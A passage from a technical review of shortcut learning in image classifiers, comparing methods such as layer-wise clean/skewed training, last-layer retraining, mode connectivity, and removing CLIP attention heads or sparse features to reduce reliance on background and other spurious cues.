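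Nobody has yet replicated the preprint, and its internal inconsistencies make replication more important than usual. In its test of inaccurate masks, for example, Evidence Reset has a worst-group accuracy of 85.4% on Waterbirds when the masks are perfect, but in the main results it reaches 93.1% with ResNet-50 and 94.5% with ViT-B/16. The general account, that a cue's influence spreads away from its original location, is plausible and agrees with what Huang and Chang found, but the exact rates and the size of the repair's benefit are much less certain.

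### Finding the patterns first

Patching requires a mask, so someone must already know what the cue is and where it appears in each picture. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) start without a mask in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They run automated concept discovery on a network trained with a shortcut to find recurring visual patterns that might encode the shortcut. They then follow these patterns from layer to layer and test whether weakening them changes what the network relies on.

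According to the abstract, which gives no figures, the patterns remain traceable through most layers and weaken only in the final stage, where the network pools its spatial detail. Wang and Lu place lock-in much earlier. Both findings can be true because a pattern can remain visible at its original location after that location no longer determines the answer. They come from different experiments, so neither confirms the other.

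Gröbner and colleagues also looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the shortcut. The patterns were still separable and still occupied coherent regions of the picture, and they predicted the label again when the researchers restored the shortcut to the data. This network may be like the invented head A. The return of predictive power is little evidence of what the network relies on, since any cue it encodes will predict the label in data where the two are correlated. The intervention is better evidence of reliance, because weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions depended on them. Without the size of that change, one can't tell whether the discovered patterns account for most of the shortcut or a small part of it.

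The term "separable" also needs care, because *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that even a highly accurate probe may rely on features that merely accompany a concept. Rane and colleagues also warn that scores from current concept methods are not comparable between layers, so a weaker score in the last stage could reflect a change in the embedding rather than in the concept.

Two other papers also try to find shortcuts without labels for the cue. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a frozen network's representations into concept directions and looks for the spurious ones. Suppressing those directions substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) accounts for networks that rely on different cues in different pictures. For each picture, it maps the regions that contribute to the shortcut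 and those that contribute to the task, then tests the maps by masking parts of the input or changing the network's internal features.

Maps like these could supply the masks that patching requires, but they would need to cover the cue well. When Wang and Lu removed connected patches amounting to 40% of each Waterbirds mask, worst-group accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.7%. Expanding the masks to include parts of the bird reduced worst-group accuracy less, to 80.9% at the most severe expansion.

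## Watermarks, backgrounds and hair colour: comparing networks trained with and without the shortcut

Activation patching works on a trained network, so it can't show what each layer would have learned from data without the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by training networks in which some layers learn from clean data, where the shortcut cue doesn't predict the label, and the rest from skewed data, where it does.

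Every network was tested on clean images, where relying on the cue leads to mistakes. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on clean Waterbirds data misclassified 2.1% of the test images, and one fine-tuned on skewed data misclassified 18.2%. The shortcut raised the error rate by 16.1 percentage points, and the experiment divides this increase among the layers. These error rates are averages over all the test images. If half the test birds are on the wrong background and nearly all the extra mistakes are on those, the network trained on skewed data misclassifies about a third of those birds.

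### Encoding and forgetting

In the simplest version, the network has two parts, the encoder and the classification head, and each can learn from clean or skewed data, which gives four networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov report the error of the two networks whose parts learned from the same data. The other two values below follow from the shares they report for the head.

| ResNet-18 on Waterbirds | Head trained on clean data | Head trained on skewed data |
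|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on clean data | 2.1% | about 2.2% |
| Encoder trained on skewed data | about 7.4% | 18.2% |

Let E(s, c) be the error with a skewed encoder and a clean head, and so on. The rise in error can then be split in two ways:

E(s, s) − E(c, c) = [E(s, s) − E(c, s)] + [E(c, s) − E(c, c)]

E(s, s) − E(c, c) = [E(s, c) − E(c, c)] + [E(s, s) − E(s, c)]

In the top line, E(s, s) − E(c, s) is the spurious feature encoding, here 16.0 points. It compares the two encoders when the head learns from skewed data, so it measures how much the skewed encoder leads the head to rely on the cue. In the bottom line, E(s, c) − E(c, c) is the core feature forgetting, here 5.3 points. It compares the encoders when the head learns from clean data. Using the cue no longer helps the head, so any extra error suggests that the skewed encoder has lost information about the bird. The remaining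 terms, 0.1 points in the top line and 10.8 in the bottom, describe the head's contribution.

The encoder accounts for almost all of the damage when the head learned from skewed data, and for a third of it when the head learned from clean data. The shares differ because most of the damage occurs only when both parts learn from skewed data. A head trained on skewed data does almost no harm on top of a clean encoder.

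### Training two networks at once

Tsoy and Konstantinov train two networks in parallel from the same starting weights. Retraining some layers of a finished network, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the head, would be simpler, but layers trained on top of finished ones may end up different from layers trained alongside the rest of the network.

To measure encoding, they make a skewed copy of a batch of clean images at each training step. One network, the anchor, trains on the clean batch, and its partner trains on the skewed batch. They then overwrite the partner's shared blocks with the anchor's. The shared blocks therefore learn only from clean data, while the partner's own blocks learn only from skewed data and adjust as the shared blocks change. To measure forgetting, they swap the batches, so the anchor learns from skewed data and the partner's own blocks learn from clean data.

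The comparison uses three datasets, each with a clean and a skewed version. In CIFAR-10, each picture has a handwritten digit blended into its top left corner. The digit is random in the clean version and usually matches the picture's class in the skewed one. In Waterbirds, each bird appears on a random background in the clean version and on one that matches its class in the skewed version. The CelebA pictures are unedited. The clean version balances hair colour and gender, while the skewed version replaces blond men with blond women, and non-blond women with non-blond men. A replacement portrait differs from the original in much more than gender, so the comparison is less tightly controlled than in the other two datasets.

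They call a skew "common" if it applies to 127 of every 128 training images and "rare" if it applies to 15 of every 16. With two classes, about half of the remaining images match the cue by chance, so only about one image in 256 contradicts a common skew and one in 32 contradicts a rare one. Even the "rare" skew is more extreme than the one in the usual Waterbirds training set, which one image in 20 contradicts.

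Tsoy and Konstantinov used three convolutional networks, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T, and a small image transformer, DeiT-Ti. They ran each experiment five times. Their main results are for networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent.

### Early for a watermark, late for gender

They divided each network into six blocks, from the initial convolutional layer to the classification head. They trained the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on skewed data, moving the boundary one block at a time from a fully skewed network to a fully clean one. A block's share of encoding is the fall in error when it joins the clean part, divided by the total fall across the series, so the shares add up to 100%.

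The table gives these shares in per cent for two of the networks with common skews.

| Cue and network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, DeiT-Ti | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Watermark, ResNet-18 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Background, DeiT-Ti | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Background, ResNet-18 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
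| Gender, DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 |
| Gender, ResNet-18 | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |

All four architectures encode the strongly blended watermark earlier than gender. DeiT-Ti does 81% of its watermark encoding in the first three blocks, but only 16% of its gender encoding.

A late share means that clean versions of the earlier blocks still pass on enough information about the cue for the later blocks to use, not that a skewed network first detects the cue late. Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested the ResNet-18 networks on pictures whose watermark digit always matched the class. The fully skewed network misclassified only 0.3% of them, compared with 4.2% for the clean one. With four clean blocks and two skewed ones, the error was 1.3%, so the last two blocks could still use the digit. With five clean blocks and a skewed head, it was 4.2% again, so the clean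 encoder had discarded the digit, or at least left it in a form that the head couldn't use.

Clean training seems to remove gender less completely, perhaps because recognising hair requires similar features. In three of the four architectures, the head's share of gender encoding was between 6% and 18%.

Pretraining also affects how much of the watermark is encoded early in the network. In a DeiT-Ti trained from scratch, the first block accounts for 24% of the encoding of the strong watermark, compared with about 1% in a pretrained one. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same two researchers, found that patches affected deeper layers more when they marked every image of a class, or marked only one class.

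Dataset and architecture together explain 83.8% of the variance in where encoding occurs in the fine-tuned networks. The frequency of the skew and the training algorithm are the main factors for forgetting, and together explain 57.0% of the variance. These figures come from the paper's results section; its introduction gives 87.0% and 62.3%. In networks trained from scratch, dataset and architecture were the main factors for forgetting too, so the role of the training algorithm may be specific to fine-tuning.

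### Which blocks may adapt

Forgetting is concentrated at the end of the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the early blocks on skewed data and the later blocks on clean data, then measured each block's share of the forgetting as the rise in error when that block was trained on skewed data too. With common skews, the head's share was between 67% and 88% for every combination of dataset and architecture.

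For the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, for example, the head accounts for 67.0% of the forgetting, or 10.8 of the 16.1 points. If only the head learns from clean data, the error therefore falls from 18.2% to about 7.4%. The fifth block accounts for another 28.6%, so if both learn from clean data, the error falls to just under 3%.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that deep layers mostly forget core features, but "forgetting" is a misleading name for the head's share of the error. That share is the error that a clean head removes while the skewed encoder stays unchanged, which is possible only because the encoder still carries the core feature. A large share for the head therefore means that the encoder has forgotten little. In the two-part split, the same 10.8 points were the head's contribution, not forgetting.

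They also measured each block separately by training that block on skewed data and the other five on clean data. The results for ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, again as percentages of the total rise, are very different.

| Forgetting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks added from the input onwards | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| One skewed block at a time | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 |

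The head's share drops from 67.0% in the top row to 0.1% in the bottom row because only the head can compensate for an encoder that learned from skewed data, whereas the whole encoder can compensate for a head that did.

The invented head B, with weights (1, 2) for bird and background, shows how changing either the encoder or the head could correct the error. If the encoder stays as it is, training on clean data can change the head's weights to (3, 0). If the head stays at (1, 2), training on clean data can change the encoder so that it puts the bird's value in both coordinates, and every waterbird then scores 3 and every landbird −3. The error then appears only when both parts are skewed. If we add the skewed parts one at a time, we attribute the whole error to whichever we add second.

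Tsoy and Konstantinov always added blocks from the input onwards, so the head came last. If they had started from the output, the head would have come first, and its share would have been the 0.1% in the bottom row. Their order is reasonable because information flows from input to output, but where they locate the forgetting depends on that order.

Single-block shares don't behave like parts of a whole either. On the watermarked pictures, the ResNet-18's single-block shares of encoding add up to 144%. On CelebA, keeping only the fifth block of VGG-11 clean raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%, which gives that block a share of −73%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block was poorly suited to passing on the cue, so the blocks around it mixed the cue with the core features and corrupted them.

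No single block accounted for the whole effect, so the researchers conclude that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network. That seems right for forgetting, but encoding was quite concentrated in some cases. In ConvNeXt-T on Waterbirds, keeping just the fourth block clean removed 78% of the rise in error. Each block's share also depends on where the researchers drew the block boundaries, since a block with more layers has more opportunity to learn or suppress the cue.

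### Do the shares predict what helps?

If encoding and forgetting describe how a shortcut develops, they should help a developer choose which layers to train differently. Tsoy and Konstantinov retrained three of the architectures on skewed data, changing the settings of one block or two neighbouring blocks. They multiplied or divided the learning rate (the size of the training steps) by 3, or the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) by 10. In another experiment, they froze all blocks but one for most of the training. They fitted a regression to test whether the encoding and forgetting shares predicted how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered.

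| Change | Variation explained by the regression | Shares jointly significant |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 36% | yes |
| Lower learning rate | 54% | yes |
| Higher weight decay | 7% | no |
| Lower weight decay | 5% | no |
| All blocks but one frozen | 32% | yes |

A higher learning rate tended to help in blocks with a large share of forgetting and to hurt in blocks with a large share of encoding. A lower rate had the opposite effect. But the regression has a separate term for the last block that nearly cancels the effect of forgetting there. For a head with three quarters of the forgetting, the regression predicts almost no benefit from changing the learning rate in either direction. This makes sense because the head's share measures what the head would gain from clean data, and these repairs use only skewed data.

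The evidence for prediction is limited. The regression covers nine combinations of dataset and architecture, and Tsoy and Konstantinov don't report testing it on any others. The percentages in the table also include the separate terms for the first and last blocks. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that developers should choose layer-wise repairs separately for each dataset and architecture.

### Retraining the head or another block

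In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues concluded from their new classification heads that the problem lies in the weights given to features, not in the features themselves. One of their tests used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, as the shortcut, and something harder to classify in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the network got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new head trained on balanced data still reached high accuracy when the bottom half showed a digit or an item of clothing, but it was much less accurate when the bottom half showed a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

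Last-layer retraining spread quickly because it takes little compute. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that it can work without group labels, except for choosing the best model. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) called it the state of the art for improving accuracy across groups.

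The two-by-two table of errors supports much of the 2022 conclusion, since a clean head removes two thirds of the damage. But the remaining 7.4% error is still more than three times that of the clean network, and the head was trained on a clean version of every training image rather than a small held-out set. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit on ImageNet. When an image had the shape of one class and the texture of another, a standard network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. A new head trained on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

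Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for the shortcut in networks whose last layer had been retrained. They used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases but none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch on the skin. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for retraining and testing. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%.

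Le and colleagues call 85.8% the worst-group accuracy because it is the accuracy on the group that was worst before the repair. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group. By the usual definition, the repair raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points, not 21.

They also mapped what individual neurons in the embedding responded to. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and the new head dropped many of the patch neurons. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Reweighting a single neuron can't separate two features that share it, though combining several neurons sometimes can. The maps don't measure how much the network relies on each feature, and Le and colleagues concede that the maps may be inaccurate. The new head set 96% of its weights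 to zero, which they take to mean that it had identified irrelevant features. But their settings, taken from Kirichenko and colleagues, include a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero, so some of those features may have been redundant rather than irrelevant.

Using an earlier layer avoids some of the losses in the final embedding. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that retraining the last layer is sometimes not enough, and that embeddings from intermediate layers are less sensitive to changes in the data than the final embedding. This is consistent with the ResNet-18 results on Waterbirds, where most of the error that a clean head couldn't remove came from the fifth block.

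Researchers can also retrain a part of the network other than the head. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned one block of a trained network at a time on a small set of images from the new conditions. Tuning the first block worked best for blurred or noisy images, a middle block for classes made up of new subtypes, such as different vegetables, and the head for Waterbirds and CelebA, where the new data had equal numbers from each group. In each case, tuning only the best block beat tuning the whole network, probably because a small dataset can change one block without overwriting what the others have learned.

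Lee and colleagues explain this pattern by suggesting that each kind of change affects one stage of processing and leaves the others intact. For shortcuts, the best layer to repair may not be the one that picked up the cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that retraining the head on clean data removed most of the damage from watermarks, backgrounds and gender, although hardly any of the encoding for watermarks and backgrounds was in the head.

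### A straight line between two networks

Researchers can also compare a network that relies on a cue with one that doesn't by looking at all their weights at once. A network's weights form a long list of numbers, which is a point in weight space (here the space of all the parameters). In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023), the test is to move from one network's point to the other's and measure the loss on the way. On a straight path, the weights at stage t are

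θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₁ + t θ₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. A barrier is a stretch where the loss is higher than a straight-line average of the losses at the two ends. Earlier research had found that simple paths without barriers often connect networks trained on the same data.

Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, placing it according to the class. They trained one ResNet-18 with the boxes and another without. To check what each network relied on, they removed the boxes, moved them to random positions, or kept them and replaced the picture behind them. Moving the boxes greatly reduced the accuracy of the network trained with them but made no difference to the network trained without them.

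Every straight path tested between two such networks had a barrier. Training an extra set of weights for the path to bend towards gave curved paths without one. But no path kept the loss low on all the altered images, because somewhere along each path the network had to switch from one cue to the other.

A barrier can also arise just because two networks have their neurons in different orders, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons. Lubana and colleagues therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, but the barriers remained.

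Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on different features if there is a barrier between them even after such reordering. The converse doesn't hold for the invented heads A and B. A has the weights (3, 0), B has (1, 2), and their midpoint is (2, 1). On pictures that follow the training pattern, every head on this line gives a score of 3 or −3, so there is no barrier. Yet A ignores the background and B depends on it. The usual training loss cannot produce a barrier between two heads on the same embedding, because it is a convex function of the head's weights. Retraining only the head can therefore change what a network relies on without this test detecting it. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but consider them mainly theoretical.

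A barrier also doesn't show where the cue is. The straight path changes every layer at once and gives a single loss curve for the pair of networks, so a high point on that curve could come from a difference in the first layer, the last, or how the two fit together. The barrier doesn't identify the cue either. Lubana and colleagues knew that the networks differed in their use of the box because they had put it in the images and could move it.

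They did find a use for barriers in repairing networks. After ordinary fine-tuning on images without boxes, a network generally still relied on the box and had no barrier between it and the original. With a large learning rate, it stopped relying on the box, and a barrier appeared. They therefore designed a training loss with one term that rewards a barrier between the new network and the original, and another that pulls together the average embeddings of images with and without the cue. They found that both terms were needed, because the first only makes the networks different, while the second determines which feature the new network drops.

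The table shows accuracy after repairing a network trained with the box in 60% of its images. Each repair method used 2,500 images without boxes. In the last column, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the box, so 10% is chance level and a high value means the network still relies on the box.

| Repair | No box | Matching box | Box at random | Box kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
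| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| New head | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Barrier method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

The new head does much worse here than on Waterbirds, and the retraining images probably explain part of the difference. On the balanced images of Kirichenko and colleagues, a head that relied on the cue made mistakes, and training corrected them. On images without a box, a head that relies on the box doesn't make those mistakes, so training can't correct them. If head B were trained only on birds against a blank background, the background coordinate would always be 0, so no training step would change the weight of 2. A head trained from scratch wouldn't start with that weight, but it could still rely on neurons that respond to both the object and the box.

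The barrier method worked less well on harder data. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Lubana and colleagues made the box's colour and position together indicate the class. When 90% of the training images had the box, the repaired network correctly classified 72.9% of images with a matching box but only 28.5% of those without one.

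## Background cues in CLIP: attention heads and sparse features

Comparing networks trained on clean and skewed data requires retraining every network, which is hardly practical for a model as large as CLIP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, instead analyzed CLIP models that were already trained. The final image embedding is a sum, so they could calculate what each attention head adds to it and remove the heads that add information about the background.

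The CLIP models were open versions trained on about two billion captioned web pictures, and they were not trained on Waterbirds. If such a model relies on backgrounds, it must have learned to do so from those pictures and captions.

### The embedding as a sum

Each layer of an image transformer computes an update and adds it to the state it received. Let P be the linear map from the last state into the space that pictures share with text. Apart from a normalisation step, the image embedding is

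z = P s₀ + Σ P aₗ + Σ P mₗ

Here s₀ is the class token's starting state, aₗ is what the attention in layer l adds to it, and mₗ is what the layer's other half adds (a small network, the MLP, that processes each position separately). The attention update is itself a sum over heads and positions. Head h in layer l contributes

cₗₕ = Σᵢ αᵢ P W sᵢ

where sᵢ is the state at position i, αᵢ is how much the class token draws from that position, and W is the head's weight matrix. Each contribution is a vector in the shared space, so one can compare it with phrases, just like the whole embedding.

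Gandelsman and colleagues tested which parts of the model matter by replacing a part's contribution with its average over many images. Averaging the contribution of every MLP in ViT-L/14, the middle of their three models, lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Averaging the early attention layers also made little difference, but averaging the last four greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the direct contribution therefore comes from the 64 heads in those four layers, although these heads depend on states computed by earlier layers.

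### Labelling the heads

TextSpan, their labelling method, searches for the image descriptions that account for most of the variation in a head's output. It starts with 3,498 candidates written by ChatGPT. It computes each description's dot product with the head's output on many images and picks the description whose dot products vary most. It then subtracts that description's direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. When the researchers kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 such descriptions could express, and replaced everything else with its average, ImageNet accuracy was still 72.8%.

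Some heads get a coherent list of descriptions. One list includes "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and another includes "Urban park greenery", "cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station". Other heads are hard to name, such as one whose list includes dogs, a bridge and the letter R.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists, marked the heads that seemed to specialise in locations, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads and kept the best result from five draws. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

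| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The random heads account for 40% of the gain in ViT-L/14 and more than half of it in ViT-B/16. Some random draws may have included location heads. Removing heads can also bias the model towards one class, whatever the picture. The worst group for ViT-L/14 was landbirds on water, so a bias towards "landbird" would have raised worst-group accuracy without reducing the model's reliance on backgrounds.

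The accuracies for all four groups in ViT-L/14 rule out a tilt as the main explanation.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 93.1% → 92.1% | 66.2% → 77.8% |
| Landbird | 47.7% → 72.9% | 94.8% → 94.9% |

Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by almost 12 points, whereas a tilt towards "landbird" would have lowered it. The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds fell from 27 to 14 points for waterbirds and from 47 to 22 for landbirds, so the location heads accounted for roughly half of the background's effect. These gaps also shrank in ViT-H/14, by more than the small gain in worst-group accuracy suggests. That model still misclassified more than a third of the waterbirds on water, which a background shortcut can't explain.

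The rest of the effect could come from unmarked heads. It could also come indirectly from the marked heads, because the method deletes only a head's own term in the final sum. A location head in layer 21 has already passed its information to layers 22 and 23, whose contributions the deletion leaves unchanged. Activation patching, by contrast, recomputes the later layers after the change. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only direct effects.

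### Heads behind right and wrong answers

Reading the lists takes time, and two readers may disagree about them. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) automates the search. For each picture where the bird and the background conflict, the method finds the head that contributes most to the difference between the two class scores. It then counts how often each head ranks first among the misclassified pictures and among the correctly classified ones. A head that ranks first more often in the errors presumably carries the background's influence, and one that ranks first more often in the correct answers presumably recognises the bird.

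(The paper's formula measures support for the correct class even on misclassified pictures. Taken literally, it would select the head that most resists the mistake, so the researchers' code presumably does something else.)

Yeo and colleagues make two changes to the model. They average out the heads linked to errors, and they amplify the bird heads. For the second change, GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and the text embeddings of each difference give a direction u. The contribution c of a bird head becomes

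c + u (c · u) / (u · u)

which doubles the part of c that lies along u. The table again shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| TextSpan, location heads removed | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Error heads removed | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Bird heads amplified | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both changes | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |

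The full method beats TextSpan by 11 to 13 points, but TextSpan only removes heads. When the new method also only removes heads, it roughly matches TextSpan on two models and trails it by ten points on the third. Its advantage comes from amplifying the bird signal, and there is no sign that it finds the background more accurately. It also needs validation pictures labelled by group, while TextSpan needs a person to read the lists.

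Yeo and colleagues also got a much lower figure for TextSpan on ViT-L/14 than the 72.9% in the original paper. The original figure is nearly as good as that of their own full method. The two teams report different accuracies for the unchanged models too, perhaps because they worded their prompts differently. They may also have marked different heads, which would support the complaint that TextSpan's results depend on who interprets the heads.

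The choice of head matters. Making both changes to random heads in ViT-L/14 reduced worst-group accuracy to 15.2%. Amplifying the same bird directions gave 45.2% in the whole embedding and 72.9% in the bird heads alone, so those heads must separate the bird from its background better than the whole embedding does.

But amplification leaves every background contribution in place, so a repair can succeed without changing whatever carries the shortcut. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) is an even clearer case. Whitening, which rescales an embedding so that it varies equally in all directions, raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without anyone having to look for the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) makes the representations of CLIP-like models insensitive to the background and keeps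 worst-group accuracy above 90%, even when every training picture follows the shortcut. A developer who only wants better accuracy may therefore not need to find the responsible heads.

### Background heads and linking heads

Yeo and colleagues then asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird, and found that different heads contributed most to correct answers. Removing these background heads made CLIP much worse at naming backgrounds, while removing the error heads had a much smaller effect. Removing the error heads also did little harm when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background, as in "A photo of a landbird on ocean". The researchers conclude that the error heads encode the link between background and bird class, not the background itself.

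Suppose, as an invented example, that the bird phrases depend only on the first coordinate of the embedding and the background phrases only on the second.

| | Contribution on water | Contribution on land |
|---|---|---|
| Background head | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Linking head | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) |

Removing the background head lowers the background score on water from 2.5 to 0.5 but doesn't change the bird score. Removing the linking head stops the background from affecting the bird score, and CLIP can still distinguish water from land. The bird classifier relies only on the linking head, even though the background head contains more information about the cue.

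ViT-L/14 doesn't fit this account well. TextSpan's descriptions for its linking head include "Majestic soaring birds" and "An image with dogs", and the caption words with the most influence on its output are mostly bird words, such as "beak" and "gull", so this head may carry a lot of information about the bird. The background head is the one with the description "Urban park greenery", which Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled a location head. In Yeo and colleagues' test, removing TextSpan's location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, while removing the linking head raised it by 7. Removing the location heads wouldn't have helped if none of them affected the bird score, so some heads that look like plain background heads must affect it too.

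The distinction also disappears in Yeo and colleagues' other main test, on pictures of men and women in various occupations. There, the same heads encode gender and link it to occupation. Yeo and colleagues suggest this is because a background fills more of the picture than gender does.

### What else a head contains

Removing a background head can also remove useful information. In Gandelsman and colleagues' test, accuracy on waterbirds on water fell by between 1 and 7.5 points in all three models, because the background had helped them classify those images. Waterbirds has only two classes, however, so a model can lose a lot of information with little effect on its accuracy.

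CounterAnimal is a harder test. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, and the model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. When Yeo and colleagues removed TextSpan's location heads, accuracy on the unusual pictures fell in all three models, for example from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L/14, even though ignoring the background should help with a picture such as a polar bear on grass. Those heads apparently also help the model tell animals apart. The full version of Yeo and colleagues' method raised accuracy only slightly, to 66.3%.

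Removing smaller pieces might do less damage. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the weights in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 into 4,096 directions, 64 per head. A language model rates each direction from 1 to 5 by how strongly a short list of its concepts relates to backgrounds or locations. The method then edits the weights directly, setting the strength of every direction rated 3 or more to zero. It finds the directions without using any images. But a rating based on words can't distinguish a direction that merely encodes the background from one that links the background to the bird.

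### A few words per picture

Other researchers leave the weights alone and split the finished embedding into smaller parts. SpLiCE, from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrites an embedding as a weighted mix of a few words or phrases. BEE compared phrases with a classifier's trained weights, whereas SpLiCE describes individual pictures. Its vocabulary consists of 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from web captions. CLIP places pictures and texts in different regions of the shared space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average from each. It then finds the weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

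|Cw − z|² + 2λ Σ wⱼ

where z is the picture's embedding and the columns of C are the phrase embeddings. The first term measures the error of the mix. The second charges for every bit of weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero and usually only 5 to 20 phrases remain. To remove a concept, one sets its weight to zero and rebuilds the embedding from the rest.

On CelebA, removing "glasses" and "eyewear" lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, but accuracy on gender only from 97% to 96%. This shows that an edit can be fairly selective, although glasses weren't a shortcut in that test. Bhalla and colleagues also applied the method to the backgrounds in Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) learns 50 concepts from the embeddings instead of using a fixed vocabulary. Removing the background concepts improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

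SpLiCE can also guide a search of the dataset. It listed "swimwear" and "bra" among the ten most common concepts in CIFAR-100's "woman" class, and the researchers then found at least 70 pictures showing these items among the class's 600. This identifies a possible shortcut but doesn't show that any classifier uses it. A listed concept may also be absent from the pictures. "Doll" ranks seventh for ImageNet's "kimono" class, which shows only real people, so CLIP must associate dolls with kimonos.

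The rebuilt embeddings are not very close to the originals, and their cosine similarity is often no better than when random vectors replace the phrases. Bhalla and colleagues reply that CLIP also encodes meaningless noise, which words can't capture, and that the rebuilt embeddings classify pictures almost as well as the originals. But the edited classifier receives only the rebuilt embedding, so a successful edit is evidence about a simplified copy of CLIP. Any part of the background cue that words can't express is lost in the rebuilding, before anyone removes a concept.

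### Muting units in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns its own features instead of using words. It turns an embedding into a longer list of numbers, called units, and then reconstructs the embedding from them. A penalty on the sum of the units' activations keeps most of them near zero. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to fine-tuned ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks, not to CLIP.

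They trained the autoencoder on the embeddings of the training images. Then they used a small set of pictures labelled by group to calculate how strongly each unit's activation correlated with the presence of the shortcut. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstructed the embedding and passed it to the original classification head. The table compares the worst-group accuracy from muting these units with that from Kirichenko and colleagues' method of fitting a new head, using 25 or 200 labelled pictures per group. In the skin-lesion pictures, the shortcut is a coloured patch.

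| Data and network | Unchanged | New head, 25 | Muting, 25 | New head, 200 | Muting, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
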